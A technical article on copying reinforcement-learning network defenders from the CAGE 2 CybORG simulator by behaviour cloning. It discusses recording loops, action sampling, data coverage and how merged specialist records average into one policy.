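# Turning trained cyber-defence policies into supervised training data, and what goes wrong when a reinforcement-learning policy is imitated

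## The simulated network, its trained defenders and the reason for copying them

Autonomous cyber defence is the design of software that monitors a computer network, detects intrusions and responds without waiting for a human operator. Much of the recent work builds this software by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly defends a simulated network and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. The result is usually a neural network that maps the program's observations to its next action. Researchers can then run that network in the simulator, record its observations and actions, and train a second program to copy it by supervised learning, the method behind spam filters and image classifiers. The copy may be smaller than the original or combine the skills of several originals, but it may also fail where they would not.

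### Learning from rewards and learning from records

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment. Here the agent is the defender and the environment is a simulated network with an attacker in it. At every step the network has a state, which covers each process, file, connection and foothold on each machine. The defender receives only an observation, a partial and sometimes mistaken summary of that state. It chooses an action, the simulation advances by one step, and the simulator issues a number, the reward. One run from reset to end is an episode, the number of steps in it is the horizon $T$, and the sum of the rewards is the return:

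$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

The defender chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid o)$ after the observation $o$. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Training provides no label for the right action at a given step, and a good action may not increase the reward until much later.

Most of the work described below uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for training. PPO runs episodes with the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out well more probable and the others less probable. It clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one.

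Behaviour cloning does without the reward. Someone records $N$ pairs of observation and action from an existing policy, the teacher, and fits a new policy to them by minimising

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

The loss is zero if the copy gives probability 1 to every action the teacher took. A pair adds about 0.7 to the sum if the copy gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives 0.01, so confident disagreement raises the loss sharply. This is the ordinary loss of a classifier, with actions as the classes. It counts every pair equally, so missing the one action that would have saved a critical server adds no more to the loss than missing a routine scan.

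Distribution shift is a difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters in use. It arises when the copy's errors lead it to states the teacher never visited, or when the attacker or the network changes.

### The CAGE 2 network

Nearly all the published experiments on copying network defenders use one simulated network. It comes from the second CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge, part of a series of public competitions, and runs on a simulator called CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym). Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group lists the challenge's release date as 1 April 2022. The scenario is old by machine-learning standards but still in use. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained the defenders in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* on a faster reimplementation of it.

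The network belongs to a factory and has 13 machines in three subnets. The user subnet holds five office machines. The enterprise subnet holds three servers and a machine that represents the defender's workplace. The operational subnet holds three ordinary hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run. Firewalls force an attacker to pass from the user subnet through the enterprise servers to reach the operational server.

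In the scenario described in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the attacker begins every episode with full control of one user machine. The defender cannot evict it from that machine, so it never wins outright and can only keep pushing the attacker back. To advance, the attacker discovers the machines on a subnet, scans one for running services, exploits a weakness to get in, and then escalates to root access (full administrative control). On the operational server, it can also use the Impact action to disrupt the service.

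The defender's observation is a string of 52 binary numbers, four for each machine. The developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus* repository lists the five patterns that the four numbers can form:

- no activity
- a scan
- an exploit detected in the previous turn
- an exploit detected earlier
- a Remove action applied to the machine

An exploit normally has a 95% chance of detection. If it is missed, the compromised machine can look identical to a quiet one. The last pattern is also ambiguous, because it appears whether or not the removal worked. A copy trained on these 52 numbers cannot distinguish such cases using a single observation.

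The defender has 145 possible actions, which Nyberg and Johnson (2024) break down in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*. Two commands, Sleep and Monitor, need no target. Each of the other eleven applies to one of the 13 machines, which gives 2 + 13 × 11 = 145. Analyse inspects a machine for signs of intrusion. Remove throws out an attacker with ordinary user access but fails against one with root access. Restore returns the machine to a clean state and works even against an attacker with root access. The remaining eight commands set up decoys, fake services that the attacker tries in vain to exploit. The challenge's documentation lists seven decoys, but the code has eight. Placing a decoy takes the defender one step, and according to Kiely and colleagues the attacker usually needs at least two to find out that it is fake.

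All rewards in the standard scenario are penalties, so the best possible return is 0. Kiely and colleagues give the reward for one step as

$$r = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - b - 10\,m$$

Here the attacker has root on $h$ ordinary hosts and $s$ servers. $b$ is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step, and $m$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. Subtracting 1 from $h$ avoids penalising the defender for the foothold it cannot remove.

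These penalties make timing important. The defender loses 10 points by leaving an enterprise server under the attacker's control for ten steps, but only 1 by restoring it. Remove carries no penalty, but the defender has to use it before the attacker escalates, and each side chooses its move without seeing the other's move in that step. Losing the operational server is far worse than anything else. According to the Turing Institute's guide, the 10-point penalty recurs every step until the defender restores the server, so leaving it for 50 steps loses more than 500 points.

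Return in this simulator is an imperfect measure of security because of bugs in the original code and the design of the penalty table. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found that the code mistook one decoy for another, applied the penalty for a compromised machine reliably only after certain kinds of exploit, and on some machines missed many more intrusions than it should have. Bates and colleagues trained some defenders with the standard penalties and others with a much simpler reward of one point for every step in which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the user subnet. With the simpler reward, the attacker held an average of 1.29 machines per step, compared with 1.41 under the standard penalties, and had privileged access to enterprise servers 1.31 times per episode, compared with 21.80. The standard penalties did protect the operational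 server better, with 0.03 disruptions per episode compared with 0.28. A teacher adapts to whatever the simulator rewards, including its flaws, and a faithful copy will inherit the resulting behaviour.

### Two scripted attackers

The challenge includes two active attackers that follow fixed rules and a third that does nothing. One active attacker, b_line, starts with the network's layout and follows a direct route to the operational server. It compromises a user machine, then one of two enterprise servers, then the third enterprise server, then its target. It never touches the three ordinary operational hosts.

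The attacker called red_meander, or Meander, starts without knowing the network's layout. It works through one subnet at a time and tries to gain privileged access to every machine there before moving on. It is slower but affects more of the network, so a defender facing it sees a wider range of observations. For that reason, Nyberg and Johnson trained only against Meander.

A defender trained against one attacker can learn habits that work against it but would fail against the other. Kiely and colleagues saw the difference in the action counts of one strong competition entry, which relied heavily on a single type of decoy against b_line but spread several types across the network and used Restore more often against red_meander.

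### Why one copy instead of several specialists

Farooq and Kunz (2024), in *A Generic Blue Agent Training Framework for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, trained a separate specialist defender against each of the two attackers, using PPO for 100,000 steps after an automated search for good training settings. They then tried to get a defender that could handle both attackers by training a finished specialist for another 100,000 steps against the other attacker. The table gives mean returns in 100-step episodes, where closer to zero is better.

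| Defender | Against b_line | Against red_meander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_line specialist | −53.68 | −87.20 | −140.88 |
| red_meander specialist | −64.30 | −58.66 | −122.96 |
| b_line specialist, retrained on red_meander | −67.85 | −83.48 | −151.33 |
| red_meander specialist, retrained on b_line | −61.55 | −137.20 | −198.75 |

(The 2024 paper prints −155.33 for the third sum. Its own columns add up to −151.33, which is also the figure in Farooq and Kunz (2025), *Combining Supervised and Reinforcement Learning to Build a Generic Defensive Cyber Agent*.)

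Each specialist does worse than its counterpart against the attacker it never trained on, and retraining made both sums worse. After retraining, the b_line specialist lost about 14 points against b_line, and the red_meander specialist lost almost 79 against red_meander. Farooq and Kunz attribute this to forgetting, which is plausible because every update during retraining comes from episodes against the new attacker, and these do nothing to preserve what the network had learned about the old one.

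Forgetting explains the losses, but not why the retrained defenders gained so little. They improved by 3.7 and 2.8 points against their new opponents. Returns varied so much between episodes that gains this small are hard to distinguish from no gain with 100 test episodes each. After 100,000 training steps against red_meander, a fresh network reached −58.66, while the retrained b_line specialist reached only −83.48. Perhaps a policy that already strongly prefers certain actions tries too few others to find better ones. The experiment can't show whether this is the cause, because each row describes one trained network, and reinforcement learning can give quite different results from one training run to the next. By comparison, Bates and colleagues trained 25 networks for every setting they compared.

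Besides retraining in sequence, another alternative to copying is to train one defender against both attackers from the start. According to Kiely and colleagues, such a defender usually copes with every attacker but does worse against each than a specialist would. Farooq and Kunz did not include one in their 2024 comparison, so their results do not show whether copying works better than mixed training.

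Another option is to keep the specialists and add a selector, which identifies the attacker and hands control to the matching defender. This approach did best in the competition. The leading entry of this kind, which also included some hand-written rules, had mean returns of about −14 against b_line and −17 against red_meander over 100 steps.

Next to those scores, specialists at −54 and −59 are weak teachers. Short training is a likely cause, since Bates and colleagues trained their defenders for 2.5 million steps, though differences between simulator versions may explain some of the gap. A copy that matched these specialists exactly would still be a poor defender by the competition's standards.

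Farooq and Kunz object to selectors because deploying several defenders takes resources and may slow each decision, and because defenders running side by side may issue conflicting actions. The second objection is weak where a selector puts only one defender in charge at a time. The extra computation is also modest here, because the specialists are small networks with two layers of 64 or 256 units, though it would grow with the number of attackers. A better reason to want a single policy is that a selector can choose the wrong defender. It has to recognise the attacker from the same incomplete observations, and both attackers begin in the user subnet, so the first few steps may provide little evidence of which one is present.

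The alternative was to record each specialist defending against its own attacker, pool the records and train one classifier on them. The classifier has to produce the action that the specialist for that attacker would have taken, but it doesn't have to identify the attacker. The best version tested had a better summed return than either specialist.

Copying a policy may be worthwhile even with a single teacher. Farooq (2025), in *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning*, says that a supervised model can make decisions faster and can show which parts of the observation most affect them, or even express the policy as rules. Both benefits depend on the kind of model. An operator can read a small decision tree from top to bottom, but Farooq's copies are random forests, which combine the votes of many trees and are much harder to follow. A large forest may also take longer to evaluate than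 a small neural network. Farooq's experiments measured return but not decision time, so the gain in speed is still a conjecture.

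## Recording what a trained defender observes and does

In 2024, Farooq and Kunz published pseudocode for recording their specialists, and they reprinted it unchanged in 2025. Small decisions in the procedure determine what a classifier can learn later, and the printed version would not run as intended.

### The published loop

For each specialist, the pseudocode describes these steps:

1. Open a file, create a simulator that contains the attacker the specialist trained against, and load the specialist.
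2. Reset the simulator to get the first observation.
3. Pass the observation to the specialist's `predict()` function, which returns an action.
4. Keep the observation under another name, because the next step will replace it.
5. Carry out the action. The simulator returns a new observation, a reward, a flag for the end of the episode and some extra information.
6. Write the old observation and the action to the file.
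7. Repeat from step 3 until the episode ends, then run the next episode.

In the recordings, each specialist faces only the kind of attacker it trained against, so the files contain nothing about how the b_line specialist would respond to red_meander.

An easy mistake in step 4 is to save the action with the new observation. After a Remove action, the 52-number table marks the machine with the "Remove applied" pattern, so the classifier would learn to respond to that pattern with Remove. In use, it might then keep choosing Remove for the same machine for the rest of the episode. Its accuracy on held-out pairs could still look excellent, because the observation would reveal the action.

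As printed, the pseudocode would loop forever after recording one episode. When that episode ends, the termination flag becomes true and nothing resets it, so the recording steps never run again. The episode counter also stays at 0, so the loop never reaches its limit. With 100-step episodes, the file would hold 100 pairs instead of 10,000. The pseudocode also raises the specialist's index from 0 to 1 before loading anything, so in Python it would skip the first specialist and record the second. In a language that numbers lists from 1, the index would be right.

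A partial repair could be worse, because the program would finish and the problem might go unnoticed. Raising only the counter would produce one episode per specialist. If the repair also cleared the flag but didn't reset the simulator, each new "episode" could continue on the network the attacker had already compromised.

Farooq and Kunz collected 10,000 pairs per specialist and trained working copies on them, so the program they ran must have differed from the printed one. The errors in the printed program leave the details of the recording uncertain, but they are no reason to doubt the results.

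A working program also has to match the current version of Stable-Baselines3, the Python library from which Farooq and Kunz took their default training settings. The library's standard loop now receives two ending flags, one for episodes that reach a natural end and one for episodes cut short by a time limit. The CAGE 2 attack has no natural end, so a loop that checks only the first flag might never stop. The `predict()` function also returns two values, the action and the policy's internal memory, but the pseudocode is written as if it returned only the action.

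A corrected loop could look like this:

```
for teacher, attacker in specialists:
    env = make_env(attacker, max_steps=T)
    for episode in range(E):
        obs = env.reset(seed=episode)
        teacher.clear_memory()
        step, done = 0, False
        while not done:
            x = copy(teacher.build_input(obs))  # all the network receives
            p = teacher.probabilities(x)
            action = sample(p)                  # or the most probable one
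            obs, reward, ended, cut_off = env.step(action)
            write(teacher, attacker, episode, step, x, p,
                  action, reward, ended, cut_off)
            step = step + 1
            done = ended or cut_off
```

The seed fixes the simulator's random choices and changes with every episode. If it stayed the same and the teacher always took its most probable action, the program could record the same episode 100 times. The `copy` keeps saved observations from being overwritten, because some simulators reuse the same block of memory for every observation.

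### Sampled or most probable actions

A PPO policy produces a probability for each of the 145 actions. During training, it samples its action from these probabilities (Farooq and Kunz, 2025). During recording, the program can keep sampling or always take the most probable action.

Stable-Baselines3 draws actions at random by default. Both `predict()` and the function that selects a discrete action, documented in *Probability Distributions*, default to `deterministic=False`. The library's quick-start example sets `deterministic=True`, so programmers who adapt it get the most probable action instead. The pseudocode calls `predict()` without this setting, which would mean random draws if the real program did the same. Farooq and Kunz do not specify which method they used in either description of the data collection.

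The labels depend on whether the recording program draws each action at random from the teacher's probabilities or always takes the most probable one. Suppose the teacher meets the same observation 1,000 times and gives Remove a probability of 0.6 and Restore 0.4. With random draws, the file contains about 600 Removes and 400 Restores, from which a classifier can estimate the teacher's probabilities. If the program always takes the most probable action, the file contains 1,000 Removes and no record that Restore had a probability of 0.4. A copy that always chooses Remove would match about 60% of the labels in the first file and all of them in the second, so accuracy figures from the two kinds of recording are not comparable.

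Sampling actions from the teacher's policy also changes which states the teacher visits. An action with a probability of 0.01 at every step occurs at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes. The recordings then include the unusual states that follow from it and the teacher's response to them. A program that always takes the most probable action never records these.

Removing the randomness can also make the teacher worse. In *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*, a forum thread about RLlib, another reinforcement-learning library, one contributor points out that the best policy may be random, in which case making it deterministic lowers performance. This could easily happen in CAGE 2. The 52 numbers in the observation don't show where the defender has placed decoys. While the network is quiet, the observation may stay the same for several steps, and a policy without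 memory that always takes its most probable action will choose the same action each time. If that action is placing a decoy, the policy may keep placing it on the same machine, whereas sampling from its action probabilities would spread the decoys out.

*Stochastic Policies Deterministic Minds*, a 2025 study of PPO on Atari games, gives evidence in the other direction. More random action choice generally made results less stable, and the study recommends starting with deterministic or nearly deterministic choice. That recommendation may not carry over to the defender, because a few frames of an Atari game usually show almost everything that matters for the next move, while the defender's observation does not. The teacher's return is easy to measure with both random and deterministic choice before recording. Whichever the program uses to record the teacher, a fair comparison of the teacher's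 return with the copy's has to run the teacher the same way.

Saving the probability of every action lets the researcher work out the most probable action for each state afterwards, even if the teacher acted by random draws. Random draws give a wider range of states.

### What to save besides the pair

The published loop discards the reward, the end-of-episode flag and the extra information from the simulator. It does not retrieve the action probabilities or record episode numbers or seeds. Besides the pairs themselves, it preserves only which specialist produced them, because each specialist has its own file.

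These take too little storage to justify leaving them out. At four bytes per number, 145 probabilities take 580 bytes per step, or about 12 megabytes for all 20,000 pairs. Training also already produces much of this information. In Le and Stadler (2025), *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, the training program stores the policy's input, the chosen action, that action's probability, the reward and the next input for every step, because PPO uses the probabilities and rewards in its updates.

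A researcher can use the probabilities as soft labels for training, and the rewards to calculate each episode's return and keep only the best episodes. Episode and step numbers make it possible to put the pairs back in order after shuffling and to avoid splitting an episode between the training and test data. If all the simulator's randomness comes from the seed, a researcher can use the seed and the list of actions to replay an episode and extract data that nobody thought to save.

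The CAGE 2 evaluation saved both sides' actions at every step and the total reward for each episode, but not what the defenders observed. From this record, Kiely and colleagues could see that two entries used similar proportions of each action, but without the observations they could not tell whether the entries followed similar strategies. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, also recorded the true condition of each machine so that they could judge which actions had worked. The copy cannot use the true condition as an input, because it will not have it in deployment, but a researcher can use it to check whether a recorded Remove action removed anything.

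General-purpose formats record more than the published loop does. D4RL, a 2020 collection of policy data for reinforcement learning from stored records, includes observations, actions, rewards and separate markers for natural endings and time limits. Minari, a later collection and file format from the Farama Foundation, stores whole episodes, including the final observation, and a description of the environment. `imitation`, a Python package of imitation-learning methods, also works with whole episodes but makes rewards optional. All three can store action probabilities as extra information, but none requires them.

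Converting a recording to one of these formats can introduce an error at the end of each episode. Stable-Baselines3 usually resets environments automatically after the last step, so the observation it returns at that point belongs to the next episode. Observation-action pairs are unaffected, but a program that also saves the next observation would join the end of one episode to the start of another unless it fetches the true final observation separately.

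### When the observation is not the policy's whole input

Behaviour cloning works best when the record includes everything the defender based its action on. Many defenders use more than the simulator's latest output. If the record leaves out part of the input, the same saved observation can appear with different actions for no visible reason.

CybORG's standard observation already depends partly on past detections. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, the observation's 52 numbers come from a wrapper, a layer of code between the simulator and the policy. The wrapper has to store past detections to distinguish a new exploit from an earlier one. A program that saves the 52 numbers captures this distinction, but one that saves the simulator's raw output does not. The copies in Farooq and Kunz's experiments took the 52 numbers as input, and neither paper describes any additional input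 for the specialists, so their pairs were probably complete in this respect.

Some defenders observe more than the 52 numbers. The table has no pattern for a scan detected several steps ago, so Zhong, Gao and Kunz (2025), in *PPO-based Agent Training for Adaptive Decoy Deployment in Cyber Defense*, added a scan memory of ten numbers, each for one machine. A number is 2 if the attacker scanned the machine in the current step, 1 if it did so only earlier in the episode and 0 if it never did. A low total suggests b_line, which scans little, and a high total suggests Meander. A recording of only the standard 52 numbers would omit some of the best evidence about which attacker is present, and a copy of several specialists needs that evidence.

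Their defender also keeps a list of the decoys it has placed, which is not among its 62 inputs. It chooses from 36 actions instead of 145, so the same action number can mean different things in the policy and in the simulator. The recording should therefore include both the policy's choice and the command the simulator carried out.

The leading competition entries raise similar problems. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team that had won the first CAGE challenge took third, fourth and fifth place in the second with defenders that combined several policies. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of design in detail. One of its specialists for b_line receives 53 numbers, the standard 52 and one that shows whether its last action succeeded. Another receives 27,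 with two for each machine and one for the last action's success. On the fourth step, a controller uses the last four steps to choose which specialist will defend for the rest of the episode. On step 50, two episodes may have the same 52 numbers but different specialists in charge, so someone who saved only those numbers could not explain why the actions differed.

The record should name the simulator version, because the extra number for success depends on it. The Alan Turing Institute's guide notes that the original code reported every Remove as successful, even when it failed, and that the repaired version fixes this. A specialist trained with the original code would always have seen a positive number after a Remove, so recording it in the repaired simulator would expose it to failure reports it had never seen in training.

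Wolk and colleagues came second with a vote among 37 PPO networks in five groups. The vote produces an action but no single set of probabilities. A recording program could save the number of votes for each action, but a share of votes is not a probability from one policy. If five networks each gave Remove a probability of 0.51, all five would vote for it, and its share of the vote would be 100%.

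Some programs also use an action mask, which rules out some actions before the policy chooses. If the mask depends on something outside the observation, such as which decoys are already in place, the copy may choose actions that the teacher could never have taken. A defender's label may not reliably show whether it used a mask, so the details of each one are worth checking. Kiely and colleagues list the ninth-place entry as PPO with masking, but Wolk and colleagues, who built it, say they tried masks and finally chose a version that used all actions and learned a numerical representation of them.

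Le and Stadler's defender is the hardest of these to record. It tracks many possible network states, called particles. After each step, the program simulates the defender's last action in earlier particles and keeps the resulting states that would have produced the observation the defender received. It then passes one of these states, picked at random, to the policy, so two identical histories can lead to different inputs. This defender would be an attractive teacher because its mean returns over 100 steps, −12.82 against b_line and −11.56 against Meander, were better than the competition winner's against both attackers. A researcher could save the state that the policy received, but the copy would then need the same particle tracking, which requires a simulator. The researcher could instead save the whole history of observations and actions and train a copy that takes a history as input.

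More ordinary additions are easier to handle:

- **Stacked observations.** Some policies receive the last few observations at once. Four sets of 52 numbers make 208 inputs. Episode and step numbers are enough to rebuild these from single observations.
- **Recurrent memory.** A recurrent network carries internal numbers from one step to the next. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 maintain a recurrent version of PPO in a companion package. The recording program has to pass the memory back to the policy at every step. If it keeps only the action, as in the published pseudocode, the policy starts with an empty memory each time and behaves differently from the teacher someone trained.
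- **Normalisation.** Some training programs subtract a running average from each input and divide by its spread. These statistics have to stay fixed during recording, or the same observation will turn into different numbers over time. The copy also needs them in use if it learned from the adjusted numbers.

Saved action probabilities provide a simple test for missing inputs. If a fixed policy gives different probabilities for the same saved observation, the record lacks part of the policy's input. If only the actions are saved, the effect of a missing input cannot be distinguished from ordinary random draws.

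### How much 10,000 pairs cover

Farooq and Kunz tested their defenders in episodes of 100 and 50 steps but do not state how long their recorded episodes were. If those had 100 steps, the 10,000 pairs for each specialist came from 100 episodes.

An event that happens in a fraction $p$ of episodes will be missing from $E$ independent episodes with probability

$$(1-p)^E$$

If an event occurs in 1% of episodes, the chance that none of 100 episodes contains it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Farooq and Kunz also set aside 20% of the pairs for testing. If they had set aside whole episodes instead, leaving 80 for training, the chance that the training data would not contain the event would be 45%.

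| Episodes | Pairs at 100 steps each | Chance of missing a 1% event | Chance of missing a 0.1% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 300,000 | practically zero | 5% |

The number of pairs is a poor guide to coverage because pairs from the same episode depend on one another. Suppose 10,000 pairs come from 100 episodes of 100 steps each. In each episode, the attacker has a 1% chance of capturing the operational server, and holds it for 20 steps if it does. On average, 0.2% of pairs then come from this emergency. If the pairs were independent, the chance of having none from it would be $0.998^{10{,}000}$, or about two in a billion. The actual chance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, because the 20 pairs appear together or not at all.

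One appearance is also very little to learn from. With 100 episodes, the chance that a 1% event appears five times or more is below half a percent. If it appears once, the classifier trains on the teacher's response to only one version of the emergency, with one particular set of other machines under attack. If each of 13 machines can show any of five patterns, there are $5^{13}$, or about 1.2 billion, possible observations. Most never occur in practice, but even the common situations have many variants.

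The events missing from a recording are often the important ones, and better teachers produce fewer of them. Bates and colleagues measured 0.03 disruptions of the operational server per episode under the standard penalties. At that rate, 100 episodes would contain about three disruptions, possibly all in the same episode. Useful actions can also be rare. In the two competition defenders that Claypoole and colleagues analysed, Remove actions that successfully cleared an attacker made up only 0.12% and 0.26% of all actions. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would therefore contain 12 or 26 examples, about one or two for each of the 13 machines.

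Shorter episodes would provide more independent starts from the same number of pairs. At 50 steps per episode, 10,000 pairs would cover 200 episodes, and the chance of missing an event that occurs in 1% of episodes would fall to 13%, provided the event is just as common in shorter episodes. But an attacker needs time to reach the operational server, and some states occur only late in an episode. Kiely and colleagues also found that the competition winner placed more decoys in short episodes and relied more on finding and removing the attacker in long ones. A copy trained on short recordings might learn the opening well but have few examples of what to do afterwards.

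Recording more long episodes is usually the better solution, and it takes little compute. Wolk and colleagues measured an average decision time of 0.27 milliseconds for a single PPO network and 27.80 milliseconds for their group of 37. At those speeds, the decisions for 300,000 pairs would take about 81 seconds with the single network and 2.3 hours with the group. The simulator adds its own running time, which can be longer. Emerson and colleagues built a lightweight version called MiniCAGE that runs up to 1,000 times faster when it simulates many computer networks in parallel. But MiniCAGE adds scan and decoy tracking to the standard observation and replaces the separate decoy commands with one per machine. Anyone using it to record a teacher trained on the original simulator would first have to translate the teacher's inputs and actions.

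## Merging the records of several specialists

Recording produces one file for each specialist, but the copy needs a single training set. Farooq and Kunz joined their two files of 10,000 pairs each, shuffled the rows and kept 20% for testing. They then searched automatically for good settings and fitted one classifier to the remaining 16,000 rows. The rows don't show which attacker was present, so where the two specialists acted differently after the same observation, the classifier has to compromise, partly according to how many rows each specialist contributed.

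### Joining and shuffling the files

Farooq and Kunz shuffled the rows because a neural network might learn too little from whichever specialist comes first in the file. This can happen to a network that adjusts its weights after every small batch, since the last several thousand rows would all come from one specialist and could overwrite what the network had learned from the other. But their search for settings chose the L-BFGS fitting method. In scikit-learn, the Python library whose settings they list, L-BFGS calculates every adjustment from the whole training set, so the order of the rows hardly matters. The order also hardly matters for the other classifier they tried, a support vector machine, which separates actions with boundaries as far as possible from the nearest examples.

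Shuffling is still necessary before the split. If a program took the last 20% of an unshuffled file for testing, all 4,000 test rows would come from the second specialist. The training set would hold 10,000 rows from the first specialist and 6,000 from the second.

The merged rows contain only observations and actions, so they don't show which specialist produced each one. An extra column would record this. The classifier must not receive that column as an input, because it won't be available in deployment, but a researcher can use it later to change the balance between specialists.

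Farooq and Kunz fitted a small network. They describe one tuned setting, 10, as the number of hidden layers, but in scikit-learn, a single 10 means one layer of ten units. With 52 inputs and up to 145 actions, such a network has at most about 2,100 adjustable weights, compared with about 117,000 in the b_line specialist's policy network.

### What a perfect learner converges to

Let $w_k$ be specialist $k$'s share of the rows, and let $d_k(o)$ be how often specialist $k$ meets observation $o$ while defending against its own attacker. The probability that a randomly chosen row contains observation $o$ and action $a$ is

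$$p(o,a) = \sum_k w_k\, d_k(o)\, \pi_k(a \mid o)$$

Behaviour cloning minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid o)$ over the rows. For any one observation, this average splits into two parts. One is the unpredictability of the recorded actions, which the copy cannot change. The other is the divergence between the copy's probabilities and the proportions in the data, and it reaches zero only when the two are equal. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the copy therefore converges to

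$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, d_k(o)\, \pi_k(a \mid o)}{\sum_k w_k\, d_k(o)}$$

The result is a weighted average of the specialists' policies, with weights that depend on the observation. Specialist $k$'s weight is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that a row with this observation came from specialist $k$. Farooq and Kunz expect the merged defender to learn to identify the attacker, and it does so implicitly, through these weights. A specialist gets all the weight for an observation that only it encounters, and the weights make no difference when both specialists would choose the same action.

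Suppose that for one observation, the b_line specialist always chooses one action and the red_meander specialist always chooses another. The observation occurs in 2% of the first specialist's steps and 0.5% of the second's. With 10,000 pairs from each, the merged file contains 200 rows with the first action and 50 with the second. The copy will give the first action a probability of 80% and the second 20%.

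These are the right weights only if the two attackers are equally common. If red_meander makes up 90% of real attacks, they should be:

| | b_line specialist | red_meander specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Frequency of the observation | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Product | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| Correct weight | 31% | 69% |

The most probable action changes, so a copy that always takes it would choose the b_line specialist's action every time, even though red_meander is the more likely attacker. In this example, the copy would switch to the red_meander specialist's action only once red_meander accounted for more than 80% of attacks.

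The shares of the data therefore act as a prior, an assumption about how common each attacker is before any evidence is available. Farooq and Kunz recorded 10,000 pairs from each specialist, which assumes that the two attackers are equally common. They made the same assumption in their test, where they added the mean returns against the two attackers with equal weight. If the merged file identifies the specialists, someone who expects a different mixture can reweight the rows instead of making new recordings. In the example, each b_line row would have a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the loss and each red_meander row a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The real proportions are harder to find, since attackers don't identify themselves and may change their methods once a defence works.

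Even with the right proportions, the most probable action may not be the best one, because the formula does not include rewards. Suppose the b_line specialist would do nothing, the red_meander specialist would use Restore, and the weights are again 80% and 20%. Restore loses 1 point against either attacker. Doing nothing loses no points against b_line but, in this example, 10 points against red_meander, or 2 points on average. The copy would do nothing, even though Restore loses fewer points on average.

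### No record of an attempt to identify the attacker

A defender that did not know which attacker it faced might take an action to find out. Kiely and colleagues class two of the simulator's actions, Monitor and Analyse, as reconnaissance because they improve the defender's knowledge of the network without repairing anything. Inspecting a second user machine could help to tell the attackers apart, because red_meander tries to take over every user machine while b_line needs only one on its way to the servers.

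A specialist faced the same attacker in every training episode, so its policy already has that attacker's identity built in. It may use Analyse to find out whether a machine is compromised, but nothing in its training rewarded it for inspecting a machine to tell one attacker from another. If neither specialist ever acts to identify its attacker, the merged records contain no examples of such an action, and recording more episodes would not add any.

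Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) study the general form of this problem in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. Their term "imitation gap" refers to the difference between a teacher's policy and the policy of a student that cannot see everything the teacher used. They prove that a student with unlimited flexibility learns the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to the student. The formula for merged specialists is a special case in which the student cannot see the attacker's identity.

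In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. A student that sees only the adjacent squares should pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn round if the goal is not there. But the recordings contain equal numbers of left and right steps from the middle of the corridor, so the student learns to match those proportions exactly by choosing at random at every step. If it has to cover 9 squares before it can see an end, a direct walk takes 9 steps and the random walk takes 81 on average.

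A second example adds a safe option that the teacher never uses. One of several doors gives a reward of 2, the others each give −2, and an additional door gives 1 to anyone who enters a code. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student doesn't know which door that is, so it opens one of the doors without a code at random. With four doors in total, including the one with the code, its average reward is −0.67, whereas learning the code would have given it 1. A student trained on the merged records of several specialists could miss a safe option in the same way, such as a decoy placement that is second best against each attacker but acceptable against both.

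Weihs and colleagues address this by having the student imitate the teacher only where it can reproduce the teacher's choices, and learn from rewards elsewhere. They train an auxiliary policy by imitation alone and measure the distance $D$ between its action probabilities and the teacher's. The imitation loss is weighted by $e^{-\alpha D}$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $D$ grows, and the reinforcement-learning loss gets the remaining weight. On the door problem, this method reached the full reward of 1, while methods that only imitated averaged −0.59. Applied to merged specialists, it would copy them where they agree or where the observation reveals the attacker, and train in the simulator for the remaining cases. It would therefore lose the main convenience of behaviour cloning, which is that it needs no rewards.

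The gap may be small on the CAGE network, because the attackers reveal much about themselves without any effort by the defender. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley and Highnam (2024) trained a selector for the first CAGE challenge, which used the same two kinds of attacker but gave the defender fewer actions.

| Defender in the first CAGE challenge | Against b_line | Against Meander |
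|---|---|---|
| b_line specialist | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Meander specialist | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Trained selector | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Selector told the attacker's identity | −10.70 | −6.12 |
| Random choice of specialist | −41.68 | −33.52 |

The trained selector did about as well as one that knew the attacker, although it could only pass control to a specialist and had no probing actions of its own. Wolk and colleagues found something similar in CAGE 2. Their defenders that knew the attacker and received error-free observations had a summed return of −30.12 over 100 steps, and their vote among 37 networks reached −30.95 without either advantage. The comparison probably understates the value of the extra information, because those defenders used mostly default settings.

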